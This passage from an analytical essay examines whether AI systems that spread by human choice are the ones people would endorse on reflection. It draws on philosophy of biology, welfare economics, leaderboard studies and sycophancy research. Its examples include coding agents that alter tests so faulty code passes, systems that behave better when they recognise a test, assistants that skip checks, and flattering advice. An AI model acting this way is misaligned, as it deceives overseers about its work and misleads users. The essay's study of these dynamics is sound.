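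Choosers who recognise a problem may have nothing better to choose. Among the Japanese Chins that Packer and colleagues measured, the highest muzzle ratio was 0.13, which gave a predicted risk of 0.83. A breeder who wanted healthier Chins could gain little by picking those with the longest muzzles and might have to cross them with another breed. Buyers of AI are in the same position if every assistant on sale has the fault they want to avoid.

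### What the models leave unexplained

AI systems don't pass on genes, and they may spread more like customs and ideas. The philosopher of biology Elliott Sober has a well-known objection to selection models of culture that applies equally to AI. His main example, in *Philosophy of Biology*, is the fall in family size in nineteenth-century Italy, from about five children per woman to about two.

Women with two children left fewer descendants than women with larger families, so by the usual biological measure the small family was the less fit trait. Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman modelled how small families could spread anyway because women found them attractive and copied one another. In models like this, a custom is fit if the people who have it influence many others, regardless of how many children they have.

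Sober objects that the model takes the attractiveness of small families as given and works out what follows. It doesn't explain why educated women came to prefer them, or why other classes then did the same, which is what a historian would most want to know. He makes the same point about evolutionary accounts of science. "It seems harmless to agree that fitter theories spread", he writes, but the question is what makes a theory fitter. In *Evolutionary theory and social science*, Sober (1998) says such models assume that if people find some ideas more attractive than others, the mix of ideas in their culture will change. Few people would dispute that or learn much from hearing it said about AI assistants.

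Joseph Fracchia and Richard Lewontin went further in 1999, denying that culture has any counterpart to biological reproduction and natural selection, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007). They thought that forcing culture into an evolutionary scheme leaves out most of the explanation, which lies in social power and the particular histories of groups. This view is striking from Lewontin, whose own three principles don't mention genes. An example from AI shows why someone might hold it. If an office switches assistants because its software supplier bundles a new one with the email program, an account of the two assistants' fitness could easily leave out the supplier's power over the office.

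Cultural evolution theorists have replied by separating stronger claims from weaker ones. Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), whose scheme the encyclopedia describes, distinguish four approaches, each stricter than the one before:

- **Populational:** researchers track how common different types of idea, tool or behaviour are over time.
- **Evolutionary:** they also explain the mix at one time by the mix just before it.
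- **Selectional:** they add that some types become more common because they suit local demands better.
- **Replicator:** they add that the types copy themselves in much the way genes do.

The hope is that Fracchia and Lewontin's complaint applies only to the strictest approaches, while most current research is populational. Nettle (2017), in *Hanging On To The Edges*, similarly separates the study of how individual learning affects whole societies from "cultural Darwinism", which treats cultural change as Darwinian selection, so researchers can study those effects without accepting cultural Darwinism.

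This reply means theorists don't have to find something in culture that behaves like a gene, but it doesn't answer Sober's objection, because a populational model can also take people's tastes as given. The encyclopedia itself concedes that selective explanations may be no better than ordinary social science where people's readiness to adopt something depends on their culture and history.

In the family-size model, however, small families could not have spread if daughters had learned their family size only from their mothers, a result that someone could easily get wrong. Suppose half the mothers in a town have five children and half have two, with equal numbers of boys and girls, and every daughter copies her mother. Only two in seven women in the next generation will have small families. For the custom to spread, women had to take it from their peers or from other women of their mothers'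 generation, and they had to find it attractive even when few people around them had adopted it. Historical evidence could refute this claim about how the custom spread. Sober himself says that social scientists have reason to care about such models when their informal assumptions about consequences are mistaken.

The encyclopedia also describes a model by Strimling, Enquist and Eriksson (2009) that separates adopting something from keeping it. A home cook learns many recipes but keeps making only a few of them. Download counts might therefore predict poorly which AI assistants will still have users in a year.

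### Naming the trait

A claim about AI selection has more content when it names a trait, as with the flattering assistants. It can also predict a change in a trait that nobody selects for. One such prediction is that if buyers keep choosing the assistants that finish a job fastest, a growing share of assistants will skip checking their work. This could be wrong if checking takes almost no time, if later versions don't inherit the habit of skipping it, or if buyers notice the mistakes and leave.

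This is also the best answer to Sober. Someone deciding whether to rely on these assistants needs to know how buyers' preference for speed will affect the assistants, and can learn that without knowing why buyers care about speed. The forecast doesn't explain why they do, though a historian of the software industry might find that the most interesting question.

A selection account can also compete with other accounts that give human choice just as large a role. In Sober's example from economics, firms may act as if they maximise profit because their managers understand the market and adjust to it, or managers may have no special skill and the inefficient firms go bankrupt. On the second account, each firm sticks to its habits and the mix of firms changes.

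The same two explanations could apply if the average AI assistant starts giving shorter answers. Developers may have retrained their assistants to be brief, or customers may have dropped the long-winded assistants while each assistant stayed the same. People make the decisions in both cases, but tracking individual products over the year would show which had happened. A developer who wanted longer answers back would need to respond differently in each case.

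### Preferences that hold still

The theory of revealed preference needs a similar constraint. Suppose a firm picks model A over model B. A month later its supplier adds model C, and the firm picks B from the three. The two choices together violate the weak axiom, because the first revealed a preference for A over B and the second revealed the opposite while A was still available.

The theory allowed the firm to stay with A or move to C. It ruled out only one of the three possible choices, the one the firm made. So the theory has some content, though not much, and it was wrong in this case.

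The firm's preferences may have changed during the month. Perhaps the staff discovered that A made mistakes in long documents, or C was so expensive that B began to look like a sensible compromise. But if a defender of the theory may assume such a change whenever two choices conflict, no choices can violate the axiom, and the theory no longer rules anything out.

People's preferences do change, so this explanation shouldn't be forbidden, but the defender should have evidence for the change besides the choice it is supposed to explain. If the staff discovered faults in A, they probably complained about them at the time, and a similar firm that had never worked with long documents should still prefer A to B.

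A forecaster can explain away a failed prediction about AI in the same way. He might predict that buyers' preference for speed will fill the market with assistants that skip their checks. If careful assistants fill the market instead, he can say that buyers must have come to value care. His forecast had content only if he said in advance what buyers would keep valuing, at least for a stated period, or what would change their minds.

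### What the chooser can see

People can choose only based on what they observe or believe. A buyer trying out an assistant sees its answers, speed and price. A developer also sees test results. Neither can directly see what the system will do in situations nobody has tried.

Müller and colleagues call this kind of evaluation "phenotypic", after the biological term for an organism's observable traits. They argue that it limits how well anyone can test for rare catastrophic failures, and that a trade-off between how useful a system is and how easily people can control it makes the danger worse.

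If an agent does something disastrous once in every 10,000 tasks, a developer who tests it on 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If customers then give the agent a million tasks, they can expect about a hundred disasters.

Boudry answers that until recently all breeders worked without any knowledge of genetics or embryology. For thousands of years, people selected dogs by their visible traits alone. He accepts that we may no longer understand what happens inside AI systems, and that this is "not without risk".

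His answer shows that people can control an animal's reproduction without understanding its biology, which is enough for his argument that AI remains domesticated. It gives less reason to expect good results. Selection on visible traits also produced pugs, many of which have trouble breathing. A pug can't hide that trouble from a vet, but an AI system that recognises a test might behave better during the test than afterwards, as Hendrycks warned.

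But the argument from Müller and colleagues has a limit too. Choosers can't select against a trait they can't see, so it may survive, but that alone is no reason to expect it to become more common. Selection makes a trait more common only if the trait helps a system get chosen or occurs alongside something that does. A rare fault unconnected to anything buyers want should be about as common after selection as before, apart from luck.

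For example, a developer might have 100 versions of a coding agent. Sixty try to fix faulty code, and the other forty sometimes alter the tests so that faulty code passes. The developer keeps and copies every version that passes. If half of the first group and three-quarters of the second pass, 30 of each survive, and the share that alter tests rises from 40% to 50%. Another round with the same pass rates raises it to 60%, even though the developer chose every survivor and wanted only working code.

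If the developer checks whether anything has altered the tests, and catches half of the offending versions that would otherwise have passed, only 15 offending versions survive the first round, alongside 30 honest ones. The offending share then falls from 40% to a third. The selection account therefore predicts that the trait will spread when the developer doesn't check and become less common when the developer checks thoroughly enough. Either prediction could be false, and a company with old versions of its agents could test both.

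The account is much less informative about why the survivors behave well. One agent may leave the tests alone out of a general habit learned in training, while another does so only when it detects that someone is checking. If the developer selects on results, these two agents do equally well. To predict which kind will be more common among the survivors, we would need to know how often training produces each kind and whether the developer ever detects the second.

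### Tuning models to a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, a public website, provides a record of this kind of selection. A visitor types in a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site ranks the models from these votes. Developers care about the ranking because journalists, researchers and the rest of the industry follow it. People choose at both stages, since visitors pick answers and developers pick which version of a model to release.

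*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these votes, covering 243 models, and found that the site let a few developers test several versions in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Singh and colleagues say that a developer often finishes with several candidates, each better at different tasks, and that a clear lead on such a leaderboard can settle which one to release. The researchers disclose that many of them work for Cohere, which enters its own models on the site and so competes with the companies they criticise.

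A developer who selects in this way is partly selecting for luck. Any measured score depends partly on chance, so the best of several scores will on average be higher than a typical one, even if the versions are equally good. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by entering the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. The margins of error were about 20 points, so chance can easily explain the gap. A developer who published the higher score would have ranked higher without selecting anything that a later model could inherit.

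To test the effect of training on data from the site, they also trained three versions of a small language model, taking none, 30% or 70% of the training examples from Chatbot Arena. They compared each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult prompts from the site's users. The three versions won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the comparisons. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. So the version with the most Arena data won more than twice as often as the version with none, but scored slightly lower on MMLU.

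This supports a forecast about a specific trait, that pressure to do well on the Arena will produce models that are better at the Arena but not better in general. The forecast could have failed, since conversations with real users might have improved both scores. But another AI model judged the comparisons instead of human voters. Singh and colleagues also changed the training data themselves, so the experiment is better evidence of what developers could gain by catering to the site than of what selection among versions has done.

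The Arena result also isn't a correlated response like the pug's airway. That would require a second trait that changed along with the Arena score, but the MMLU scores barely moved, and the version with a moderate amount of Arena data did worse than the version with the most. Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market is a closer match, since charging for tokens shortened the answers and reduced their accuracy, but that market had no customers. A developer could show a correlated response with real voters if it measured something they rarely check, such as invented references, in all of its private versions and found more of it in the ones voters liked best.

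Even a model that pleases Arena voters may not suit other people. The site's users are disproportionately software developers, and it doesn't accept prompts longer than 12,000 characters. One released sample of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer. A law firm that wants help with long contracts learns little from these votes. It also may not be able to buy the winning model, because Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard is the one a developer offers to customers.

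## Reflective endorsement and how to separate it from other causes of spread

A visitor to Chatbot Arena votes for the answer he likes at that moment, and a customer who renews a subscription may just be too busy to cancel. To find out whether the AI systems that spread are the ones people want, we need a measure of what people want that is separate from votes, renewals and downloads. One such measure is reflective endorsement. A person reflectively endorses an AI system if she would approve of choosing it given the relevant information, time to think and no pressure from others.

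On a quiet Sunday, with her marks from two practice exams in front of her, the student whose assistant writes her essays might say that she wants to continue, or that she wants to stop. Philosophers and economists have proposed several sets of conditions under which her answer should count.

### Better-informed desires

Learning a fact can remove a desire. In *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, Loeb (1995) gives the example of a thirsty person who no longer wants to drink from a glass after learning that it holds poison. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind.

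Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, imagines an ordinary person, A, and an adviser, A+, who is A with full knowledge of himself and his circumstances, an unlimited imagination and faultless reasoning about means and ends. Railton then asks what A+ would want A to want if he were in A's place.

In Railton's example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, a better-informed version of him, knows this. He also knows how little Lonnie would enjoy clear fluids, but would still want Lonnie to want them. Railton holds that the facts about Lonnie's condition make the fluids good for him, and that Lonnie-Plus's wishes only reflect those facts.

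The question is what A+ wants for A, rather than for himself, because the two may need different things. A+ already has all the information, so he doesn't need more, but he may well want A to look for some. Similarly, a fully informed version of the student wouldn't need a tutor but might still want the student to have one.

### Approving of one's own desires

A person can also know all the relevant facts and still act on a desire she rejects. In a 1971 article, *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Harry Frankfurt described an addict who desires a drug and also desires not to be moved by that desire. This second desire is a second-order desire, meaning a desire about another desire. When the addict takes the drug, he acts on a desire he does not endorse.

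Frankfurt's test and Railton's can give different results. Lonnie might wholeheartedly approve of his craving for milk, in which case he would pass Frankfurt's test but fail Railton's. The same could be true of someone who is content with an AI companion because he doesn't know that it shares his conversations with advertisers. Another user may already know exactly how late her companion keeps her up, and wish every night that she didn't want to open it.

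Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein gave a more practical standard in *Nudge* (2008), a book about steering people's choices without forbidding anything. They wanted such policies to make choosers better off, "as judged by themselves". Sunstein's *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017) sorts the cases this phrase covers. In one, Luke wants to take his heart medication but forgets, and he is glad when his doctor sends text reminders. In another, Ted wishes he had never started smoking and quits after the government puts graphic pictures on the packets. Sunstein describes people like Ted as having second-order preferences, much as Frankfurt would.

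Mary's case is harder because she prefers whichever health plan her insurer automatically enrols her in. This could be the cheap Bronze plan or the expensive Gold plan, and she would judge herself better off with either one once she had it. Sunstein accepts that her own judgement cannot settle which plan to give her, and he thinks some direct inquiry into her welfare is unavoidable. The standard still excludes any plan she would dislike once she had it.

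Robert Sugden, an economist who debated the phrase with Sunstein, doubts that contentment after a choice is stable. In Sunstein's example, Thomas agrees to an operation after his doctor stresses the benefits. Shortly before the operation, Thomas might read a website that stresses the risks and wish he had refused. Sugden argues that the standard gives no guidance unless it determines which of the judgements people make in different contexts should count.

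Default assistants on phones raise the same difficulty. If an owner would have been content with any assistant the phone maker installed, her contentment is no evidence that she would have picked this one.

### Staying close to choices

Some economists distrust hypothetical desires and rely on what people actually choose. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel 2008; final version 2009) defines welfare directly in terms of choice. It separates the options from the ancillary conditions, which are features of the situation, such as the order of a list or the time of day, that may affect a choice but that a planner treats as irrelevant. A person unambiguously chooses x over y if she never chooses y when x is available, whatever the ancillary conditions.

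If a manager always picks assistant A over assistant B, wherever they appear on the supplier's list, he unambiguously chooses A over B. If he picks whichever comes first, he unambiguously chooses neither over the other, and Bernheim and Rangel are willing to leave the two unranked. They prove that unambiguous choice never forms a cycle, with A over B, B over C and C over A, provided that the choices they count include some from every finite set of options. So in every finite set, at least one option has no other unambiguously chosen over it.

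They also allow an analyst to exclude choices that people made while misperceiving their options. Their example is an American visitor to Britain who looks left before stepping into the road, even though he knows that traffic comes from the right. They define a mistake as a choice that is made in a suspect situation and contradicted by the person's choices in situations that are not suspect. Evidence that a situation is suspect might be a failed test of knowledge or the person's statement that she misunderstood something.

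This definition works well for an office worker who buys an AI subscription thinking it covers her whole team, and cancels when she learns that it doesn't. It is less helpful for someone who decides at noon to close her AI companion at eleven that night, and at eleven decides to keep talking, because she may understand her options equally well both times.

One might ask her which of the two choices she wants to count. Bernheim and Rangel answer that her reply would be one more choice. She would have to make it in advance, at the same distance from the temptation as her choice at noon, so it can't show that choosing from a distance is better. To defend it, she would need a further choice about that choice, and so on without end. Frankfurt's account faces a similar problem, because it is unclear why a desire should have more authority just because it is about another desire.

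Reflective endorsement, as defined here, is the judgement a chooser makes with time and without pressure. This will usually favour what someone thinks at noon over what they think at eleven at night. That is a choice about what to measure, and people who think a pleasure is best judged while one is having it may reject it.

### Advisers who are strangers

Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, criticized theories that rely on a fully informed adviser. Norlin's (1995) review of the article sets out two arguments. The first is that a person may not care about what her adviser cares about. Someone who freely points out her friends' faults may lack the empathy to feel how much this hurts them. Her adviser needs that empathy to understand the situation fully, and would then have wishes that she does not care about. Norlin compares her to someone who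 hates chocolate, who has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of herself is obsessed with chocolate.

Rosati's second argument is that such an adviser may be impossible. To compare a life of sympathetic attention to others with a life of resolute obtuseness, he would have to appreciate both from the inside. Normal people can appreciate either life only if they are already a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would be so changeable that he would have no personality of his own on which to base a preference. Murphy (1999) reports David Sobel's related objection that the limits these theories remove play a fundamental role in shaping how we value things at all.

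Norlin replies that Rosati raises difficult problems but doesn't prove that the adviser is impossible. He also points out that her arguments apply only to theories that require a person to know everything about their options. Rosati might accept a theory that required only what the person is capable of knowing. She herself speaks of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. Another of her arguments is that people hold ideals that conflict with their present motives. Beaulieu (1997) answers it by counting those ideals among the motives.

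Zhuang (2025) argues that Railton's theory has trouble giving people a reason to follow their informed selves, unless it becomes circular. But reflective endorsement, as used here, requires only that the actual chooser have the relevant information, and that is enough for most choices about AI. For example, hospital managers who learn that their note-writing system gets one drug dose in a thousand wrong can judge the system without becoming different people. Rosati's objections are more serious for someone deciding whether to spend years with an AI companion, because the choice may affect what she later cares about.

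### Whether there is a preference to recover

A deeper objection is that people may have no underlying preferences for reflection to uncover. When people's choices depend on irrelevant circumstances, behavioural economists often treat the choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this practice assumes a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and they find no psychological basis for such an agent.

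In one experiment, students put a price on a coffee mug. Those who were given the mug and then asked what they would sell it for gave a median of $7.12. Those who chose between receiving the mug and receiving money gave a median of $3.12. Both groups could leave with either the mug or money, so it is hard to see a good reason for the gap. But it doesn't follow that one price is the true value and the other an error.

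More reasoning power might not settle what a person prefers. Infante and colleagues imagine an ordinary man, Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit the cafeteria displays more prominently, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and all the information in the world. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give and how much good the fruit would do. If nothing in his values determines how to weigh the two, he can take the more prominent one without making an error in reasoning. In that case he would choose as Joe does, and Joe would have no hidden preference for the planner to satisfy.

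Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clearly mistakes, even without a theory of the inner self. For example, energy companies sell an identical product under complicated tariffs, and customers often fail to find the cheapest. Someone who pays a reseller twice the price for the same AI model makes the same kind of mistake. But someone who likes a chatty assistant on Monday and a terse one on Friday may have no settled preference between them.

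Defenders of informed preferences have several replies. Railton sees no problem if A+ finds several options equally good, since A then has several best options. He also suggests that we already know fairly well how a person's desires change when she learns one new fact, and that a long series of such changes might lead to A+. This works only if the order in which she learns the facts doesn't affect the final result, which Railton calls a big "if". The mug experiment is a reason to doubt it, at least where a person's first impression affects the rest.

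A defender can also drop the inner agent. Suppose a man wants to sleep well, believes that his companion app keeps him awake, and regrets every late night. His attitudes conflict, and the smallest change that would reconcile them is to close the app earlier. This conclusion depends only on attitudes he has now. The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied to criticism of his work by Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, and their *On the Econ within* (2016) acknowledges that he does not fully endorse the approach they were attacking.

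A study of spread should record a tie when reflection produces no stable answer. If a user's preference between a warm assistant and a blunt one depends on which she saw first, for example, she should count as endorsing both equally. Some questions about what people really want will then have no answer, but the clear cases remain usable.

### How the emptiness returns

Reflective endorsement was supposed to make "people get the AI they want" a claim that could be false, but it fails to do so if people use it to explain away any contrary evidence. Suppose a critic of AI companies says that assistants are spreading against their users' reflective wishes, and a survey then finds that well-informed users like their assistants. The critic could answer that anyone who likes such a product cannot have reflected properly. A defender of the companies could likewise insist that users who complain but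 keep paying must endorse the product deep down.

Sugden made a similar complaint about *Nudge* in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*. He argued that Thaler and Sunstein switch between a broad reading of "as judged by themselves" that no longer amounts to a rejection of paternalism and a more meaningful reading that applies to far fewer cases.

Bernheim and Rangel's method can fail if the analyst excludes too few choices or too many. If the analyst counts every choice, nothing in a set of options can be unambiguously chosen over what a person picked from it. The pick then counts as impossible to improve on within that set, and every popular assistant passes the test. If the analyst can exclude choices freely, he can discard conflicting ones until the rest agree, since any single choice is consistent with itself. Bernheim and Rangel want each exclusion to rest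 on evidence that the person processed information badly, which an analyst can collect without first deciding whether the person's choice was good.

The way researchers ask also affects the answer. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any self-control issue, large or small, and 70% said yes. Sugden objected that this set a very low bar and that the question was itself a nudge, because it began by saying that many people believe they have such an issue. He suggested looking at how many people use devices that restrain them. He cites a news report about a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, where a panic button led to about 3,000 accounts being locked each week, or roughly 0.1% of users. Someone who chose between these two measures after seeing the results could report that self-control problems are either very common or fairly rare.

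Before they measure spread, researchers therefore have to specify whose approval counts, what information those people will receive, which alternatives they will compare, when they will answer, and how the study will treat people who change their minds. For example, they might show the student her practice marks on a day without a deadline, then ask whether she would rather keep the assistant that writes her essays or switch to one that only comments on her drafts. If she and most students like her would keep the first, its popularity is not evidence of divergence, even if outsiders think the assistant is very bad for them.

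### Dividing spread into two parts

Once the standard is fixed, each AI system in a population can have three scores. Its spread, w, is the number of successors it leaves, as in the Price equation. Its endorsement score, u, measures how strongly its choosers would endorse it on reflection. Its trait score, z, measures a trait such as how much it flatters its users.

In 1983 the biologists Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold published a method for separating selection on one trait from selection on others that vary with it. They used multiple regression, which finds the weighted sum of several quantities that best predicts another. Applying their method to AI systems and reflective endorsement is an illustration devised here, with invented numbers. The regression is:

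w = a + b_u · u + b_z · z + e

Here a is a constant and e is the part of a system's spread that the other terms don't predict. The coefficient b_u is how much more a system spreads, on average, for each extra point of endorsement, among systems that flatter equally. Similarly, b_z is how much more it spreads for each extra point of flattery, among systems that people endorse equally.

If inheritance is faithful, the Price equation reduces to Δz = Cov(w, z) / W, where W is again the average of w. We can then replace w with the right-hand side of the regression. The constant has no covariance with anything, and the regression method ensures that e has none with z. This leaves:

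Δz = [b_u · Cov(u, z) + b_z · Var(z)] / W

Var(z), the variance of the trait, measures how much systems differ in it. The first term in the brackets is the change that comes through endorsement. It is positive if people endorse flattering systems more and endorsement helps systems spread. The second term is the change that endorsement does not account for. A divergence exists when b_z is above zero, provided the coefficient reflects an effect of the trait itself.

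Suppose that W and Var(z) are both 1 and that b_u is 0.5. Three populations of assistants might then look like this:

| | Cov(u, z) | b_z | Change through endorsement | Change beyond endorsement | Total change in average flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users endorse flattery less, and only endorsement matters | −0.2 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Users endorse flattery less, but it helps assistants spread | −0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
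| Users endorse flattery more, and only endorsement matters | +0.4 | 0 | +0.2 | 0 | +0.2 |

Flattery rises by exactly the same amount in the second and third populations, although users in the second would, on reflection, prefer less of it. In the third, it rises because users would approve of it on reflection, so a critic who dislikes flattery is objecting to their taste. Nobody could tell these populations apart by watching flattery become more common, so a rising trait does not by itself show divergence.

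Divergence can also occur when a trait's average falls. If b_z in the second population were 0.05 instead of 0.3, average flattery would fall by 0.05, half as much as it would from users' endorsement alone.

The formula also lets us test the optimistic view that choice makes the spread of AI benign. If that view is right, b_u should be positive and b_z should be close to zero for the traits that matter. A negative b_z would not support the view, because it can reflect the same problem with the trait defined the opposite way. For example, if checking its work makes an assistant spread less than users' endorsement of checking would predict, then skipping the checks makes it spread more.

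Even a b_z of zero doesn't show how good the available systems are, because the regression only compares them with one another, and people may be choosing the least bad. If every assistant on sale flatters to the same degree, Var(z) is zero, and no amount of data on those assistants could show how flattery affects their spread.

### What else can raise the coefficient

A positive b_z in real data would not prove a divergence, because an unmeasured factor might cause it. Suppose flattering assistants also tend to be faster because their makers own more computers. Users would endorse the speed, but the researchers' survey asked only about answer quality, so u does not include speed. The estimated effect of flattery would then include some of the spread that speed caused.

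Omitting speed from the regression can bias b_z, the coefficient on flattery. If each point of speed adds 0.4 to spread, and each extra point of flattery goes with half a point more speed among equally endorsed assistants, b_z will be 0.2 even if flattery has no effect. If the flattering assistants were slower instead, b_z would be too low, which could hide a divergence between endorsement and spread. A correlated response can mislead in the same way if the regression omits the trait that choosers actually favour.

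Measuring endorsement poorly has a similar effect. In the third population in the table, only endorsement matters. Suppose the variance of u is 1 and the survey adds random error with the same variance. The regression would then give a b_z of about 0.11 instead of zero, because flattery is correlated with true endorsement in that population and its coefficient picks up some of endorsement's effect. In a population where users endorse flattery less, the same error would push b_z down. Anyone claiming a divergence therefore has to show both that the coefficient was positive and that the survey was accurate.

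### Mistakes that favour no trait

People can also make choices they would not endorse on reflection without helping any trait spread. For example, two note-writing assistants might have confusingly similar names. Suppose a thousand hospitals want the first and another thousand want the second, but a hundred in each group order the wrong one. Two hundred hospitals then have a system they would not endorse, but each assistant still has a thousand customers, so the mistakes have not made either one spread more.

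More generally, mistakes unrelated to a system's inherited traits end up in e and do not change z on average. Drift could still change z, for instance if clerks happened to confuse the names more often in one direction.

If buyers began ordering at random, b_u would fall towards zero, because endorsement would no longer influence what they bought. Buyers might be badly served, but b_z would also be zero, and the assistants would not spread because of any trait they had.

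Mistaken orders lead to selection when an inherited trait causes them. If a company deliberately gave its assistant a name like its rival's and kept that name for every later version, the name would be such a trait. More hospitals would order that assistant by mistake than would mistakenly order another in its place, so the coefficient for having such a name would be positive. To distinguish this from clerks' harmless mix-ups, researchers would need to know which assistant each hospital had meant to buy, as well as how many hospitals had the wrong one.

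## When users choose what they would not endorse

A person who talks to an AI companion until one in the morning chose the companion herself and suffers most of the ill effects, such as being tired the next day. If she would not endorse her choices on reflection, a defender of the reduction claim can't explain this by saying that someone else chose for her.

To show that what spreads can differ from what users would endorse, researchers need evidence that users respond well to a trait they wouldn't endorse on reflection, that this response helps systems with the trait gain users, hours of use or successors, and that later versions keep the trait. Most studies of AI users examine only what users prefer.

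### From a click to the next version

A rating, a click or a return visit takes a moment, but developers can store it and use it in later development. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two ways this happens with ChatGPT. During reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, OpenAI scores the model's responses, partly on whether users like them, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of response more likely. When a new version looks promising, OpenAI also runs an A/B test, which gives that version to a small number of users and compares it with the current one on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people use the product.

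Suppose a user asks whether to leave a steady job and open a café. The assistant calls the plan brave and brilliant, and she clicks the thumbs-up. Training on thousands of such clicks could make gushing answers more common in the next version. If that version does well in an A/B test, the developer releases it to everyone. The click recorded how she felt when she read the answer. She might judge the advice differently a year later, but the product gives her no way to record that.

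An A/B test selects between finished versions, while training makes a successor differ from its parent. The Price equation counts that difference in its term for imperfect inheritance. The regression that separates endorsement from other causes of spread assumes that successors inherit their parents' traits unchanged, so it would miss flattery that entered a lineage through training.

### Two selves with one record of behaviour

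*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. Her host might conclude that she loves them and refill the bowl, while she hopes he will move it elsewhere.

Their model divides a user of an online platform into an impulsive self and a reflective self. The user goes through a series of items, such as posts or videos. After each item, the impulsive self may go on to the next one before the reflective self can object. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. It also decides whether to visit the platform at all, taking into account how long the impulsive self is likely to keep the user there.

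Kleinberg and colleagues model a platform that aims to make users happy but can observe only how long each session lasts. Any harm in the model therefore comes from misreading behaviour rather than from greed.

Let v be the value of an item to the reflective self while she is still interested, and let the time it takes be worth 1 to her elsewhere. After each item, the chance that she is still interested is q. The chance that an item makes the impulsive self carry on is p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness". On average:

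Items per session = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

Value of a session = (v − 1) / (1 − q) − p / (1 − p)

The term 1 / (1 − q) is the number of items she wants. The term p / (1 − p) is the number she consumes after losing interest. Each of these gives her no benefit and leaves her worse off by 1.

Suppose v is 2. If q is 0.8, she wants five items and gains 1 from each. The table shows what happens when the platform makes its content more moreish or, in the last row, interesting for longer.

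| Moreishness (p) | Lasting interest (q) | Items per session | Value to the reflective self |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | 2 |
| 5/6 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |

If a platform raised p step by step, sessions would grow from five items to ten while the user's gain fell from 5 to 0, whereas raising q would produce the same growth while doubling her gain. The platform cannot tell from session length alone which of these it has done. If p goes above 5/6, a visit leaves her worse off, and she abruptly stops coming.

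Content that is hard to put down may also be better, so more moreishness is not always worse. Suppose v = 2 + 0.8p. The user's gain then rises from 5 to a peak of 6 when p is 0.5 and sessions average six items. A platform that kept pushing for longer sessions would raise p to about 0.9, where sessions average nearly 14 items and her gain is zero.

Kleinberg and colleagues wrote about media platforms, but an item in their model could also be one exchange with an AI assistant that ends every answer by offering something more. If a developer kept whichever version produced the longest sessions, the offers would spread through later versions. The model assumes preference, spread and inheritance, and uses no data from any real product.

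The model also assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the ones that count, much as reflective endorsement does. Because the reflective self knows roughly what a visit is worth, she never keeps returning to a platform that is worse than staying away. The divergence in this model therefore leaves users worse off only relative to a better product. The claim that AI companions leave regular users worse off than having no companion needs further support, such as evidence that users misjudge how the companion affects them.

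### Advice that takes the user's side

The best-studied candidate for such a trait is sycophancy, or unwarranted agreement or flattery. According to *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that people's ratings can favour answers that agree with the user even when those answers are no more truthful.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied sycophancy in personal advice. They gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong. On average, the models affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of cases.

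They then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of these disputes and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. One also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with an approving or a disapproving assistant. Answers in the table are all on seven-point scales.

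| Experiment | Participants | Effect of approval on feeling in the right | On willingness to repair the relationship | On intention to return to the adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying style | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.83 |
| Imagined dispute, varying supposed author | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.96 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.61 |

Participants also rated the approving replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. Participants trusted the reply more when they believed a human had written it, but this belief didn't change how much it swayed them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had reported two of these experiments in a preprint. The experiment they added for the journal, which tested the effect of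 the supposed author, had consistent results.

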